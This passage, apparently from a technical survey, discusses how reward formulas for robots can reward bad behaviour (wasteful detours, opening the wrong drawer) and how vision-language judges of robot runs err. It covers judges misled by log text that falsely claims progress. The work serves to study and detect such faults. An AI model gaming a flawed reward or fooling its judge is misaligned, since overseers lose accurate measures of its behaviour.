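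In the warehouse, the formula $d - 2(1+c)$ gives the brisk cart a reward of 15 for 19 deliveries and one collision. Suppose $Q$ is the energy saved. The search might then find a cart that makes the same deliveries by long detours, using 80 units of energy instead of 50. Its reward is still 15, so the formula doesn't discourage the waste. If carts that drove close to people could earn at most 5, the formula would strongly discourage near misses, even though it has no term for them.

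Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every reward formula allows some bad policy to outscore some good one, so how much reward the bad behaviour earns matters more than whether it exists. If it earns the same as good behaviour, training may lead to either, and if it earns more, better training is likely to make the agent behave worse.

A cheaper version of the search uses runs recorded before training. Luo and colleagues start from a standard result for training that penalises departures from an initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy gives each run $\tau$ the probability

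$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward for the run and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is stronger. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it can replace.

Suppose 17% of a robot's runs succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% accomplish little. Suppose a visual reward scores these three kinds of run 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.5 (the rewards and $\beta$ are invented). The new shares are about 35%, 23% and 42%. Wrong-drawer runs become more common even though successes score higher, because both replace runs that score 0.1.

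Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, they predicted that wrong stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training on Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The rule held in all nine studies they applied it to. They tested it on visual rewards, but the calculation requires only a reward for each run. Designers could therefore try it on an evolved formula by sorting old runs by outcome and comparing their average returns.

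If one of these searches finds bad behaviour that scores well, the objective has a real fault, whether or not ordinary training would reach that behaviour. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the result depends on how thorough the search was and on whether $Q$ measures the right thing.

### Vision-language models as judges

People can't watch every run from a large search, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to judge them. The BIRD study included one such model, Claude Opus 5. Human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the score was low, middling or high. The model's ratings differed by about as much as people's on low-scoring policies, but by about 0.42 on high-scoring ones. The way the benchmark scores hopping may explain some of that larger difference. But people's ratings were much closer to the same scores,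 so the model probably made mistakes too. This is a serious weakness because a search has to choose between good formulas in its later rounds.

Larger studies also find that these judges make many mistakes. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) gave 13 models 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 public sources and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated. Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were built from.

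Some of these errors come partly from the camera view. In one attempt, a gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. The grapes seemed to be in its jaws from one angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and still judged the attempt a success. Cropping the images to the region that shows whether the attempt succeeded raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points, so poor framing is only part of the problem.

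Combining several models helped only slightly, even though they mostly made different mistakes. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55.

It is also hard to predict which way a judge will err. Navasardyan and colleagues informally read some of one model's reasoning and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026) was more likely to miss a success than to accept a failure. It agreed with human labels on 78 of 100 clips of real robots, but it missed about a third of the successes and labelled only a tenth of the failures as successes. Designers therefore need to check a judge against human labels on their own task.

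Judging how well a robot did a task is harder than judging whether it succeeded. In *VISOR*, Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes. When the models had to grade quality as well as success, the best result on any task was 48% correct. They often missed hesitation, vibration and slight collisions, which a success rate also misses, and sometimes ignored what happened in the middle of a run because the end looked right. The models were nearly always confident, so designers couldn't use low confidence to pick out clips for a person to check.

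Text can mislead a judge too. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, found that a line of text falsely claiming progress made three current models change correct verdicts. Adding a warning that the text might be wrong removed most of the effect.

Models can come close to human agreement when the evidence is easy to see. In *$R^3$* (2026), three models each agreed with the majority of three people on 90 to 93 of 100 written answers about a scene, while the individual people agreed with that majority on about 95. A model that judges such answers well may still be unable to tell whether a gripper is touching a handle.

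Sometimes the judge is right and the automatic test of success is wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot runs. In about a quarter of them, a success condition was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. When a judge and a fitness score disagree, a person should look at the clip before deciding which to trust.

### When the judge also steers the search

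Some methods, such as RDA, use a model's ratings as the fitness score, so the model judge's mistakes affect which formulas survive. Suppose four of 40 formulas train good agents, and the judge is right three quarters of the time about both good and bad ones. It passes three of the four good agents and nine of the 36 bad ones, so nine of the 12 agents it passes are bad. Repeating the ratings may not help, since Saurabh and colleagues ran their judges ten times and got nearly the same results each time.

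Like any fitness score, the judge then can't independently check the winning formula. The same problem arises when human preferences steer the search, as in REvolve, because a second group of people watching from the same camera angle will probably miss the same things as the first.

Testing the judge's accuracy beforehand may not reveal the danger. In the drawer experiment, Robometer gave a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But that figure averages over two kinds of failure:

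$$0.85 \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$$

Robometer ranked successes above wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. For other failures, the figure was about 91%. Wrong-object failures made up only about 17% of the failures, but training then increased them. A judge's accuracy on ordinary runs can therefore overstate its accuracy on the agents it helps to select.

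Luo and colleagues repaired the problem in their case by rendering each run again with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on Robometer's scores for these images raised successes by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The repair depended on knowing what was wrong with the judge's scores, which they learned from the simulator's own record.

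An independent check could use force readings, object positions or another camera angle. A different model given the same images is a weaker check, because both may miss whatever the images don't show. People should also watch some of the highest-scoring runs, where a fault in the judge is most likely to have affected the choice of formula.

### Situations nobody has tried

Passing all these tests gives evidence about the situations they cover. Suppose designers watch 300 independent runs in randomly drawn situations and see no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so a rate of nearly 1% remains plausible. At that rate, a warehouse whose carts complete 10,000 runs a day could have almost 100 serious failures a day.

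Even that estimate holds only for the agent that the designers watched, and only if the situations in use resemble those in the test.

Designers can search for bad behaviour across situations as well as policies, by having a program vary the layout, loads and sensor faults until an agent fails. This can uncover rare combinations that random tests would miss. But the program can vary only what the simulator contains, so a simulated warehouse without people will never show an agent nearly hitting someone.
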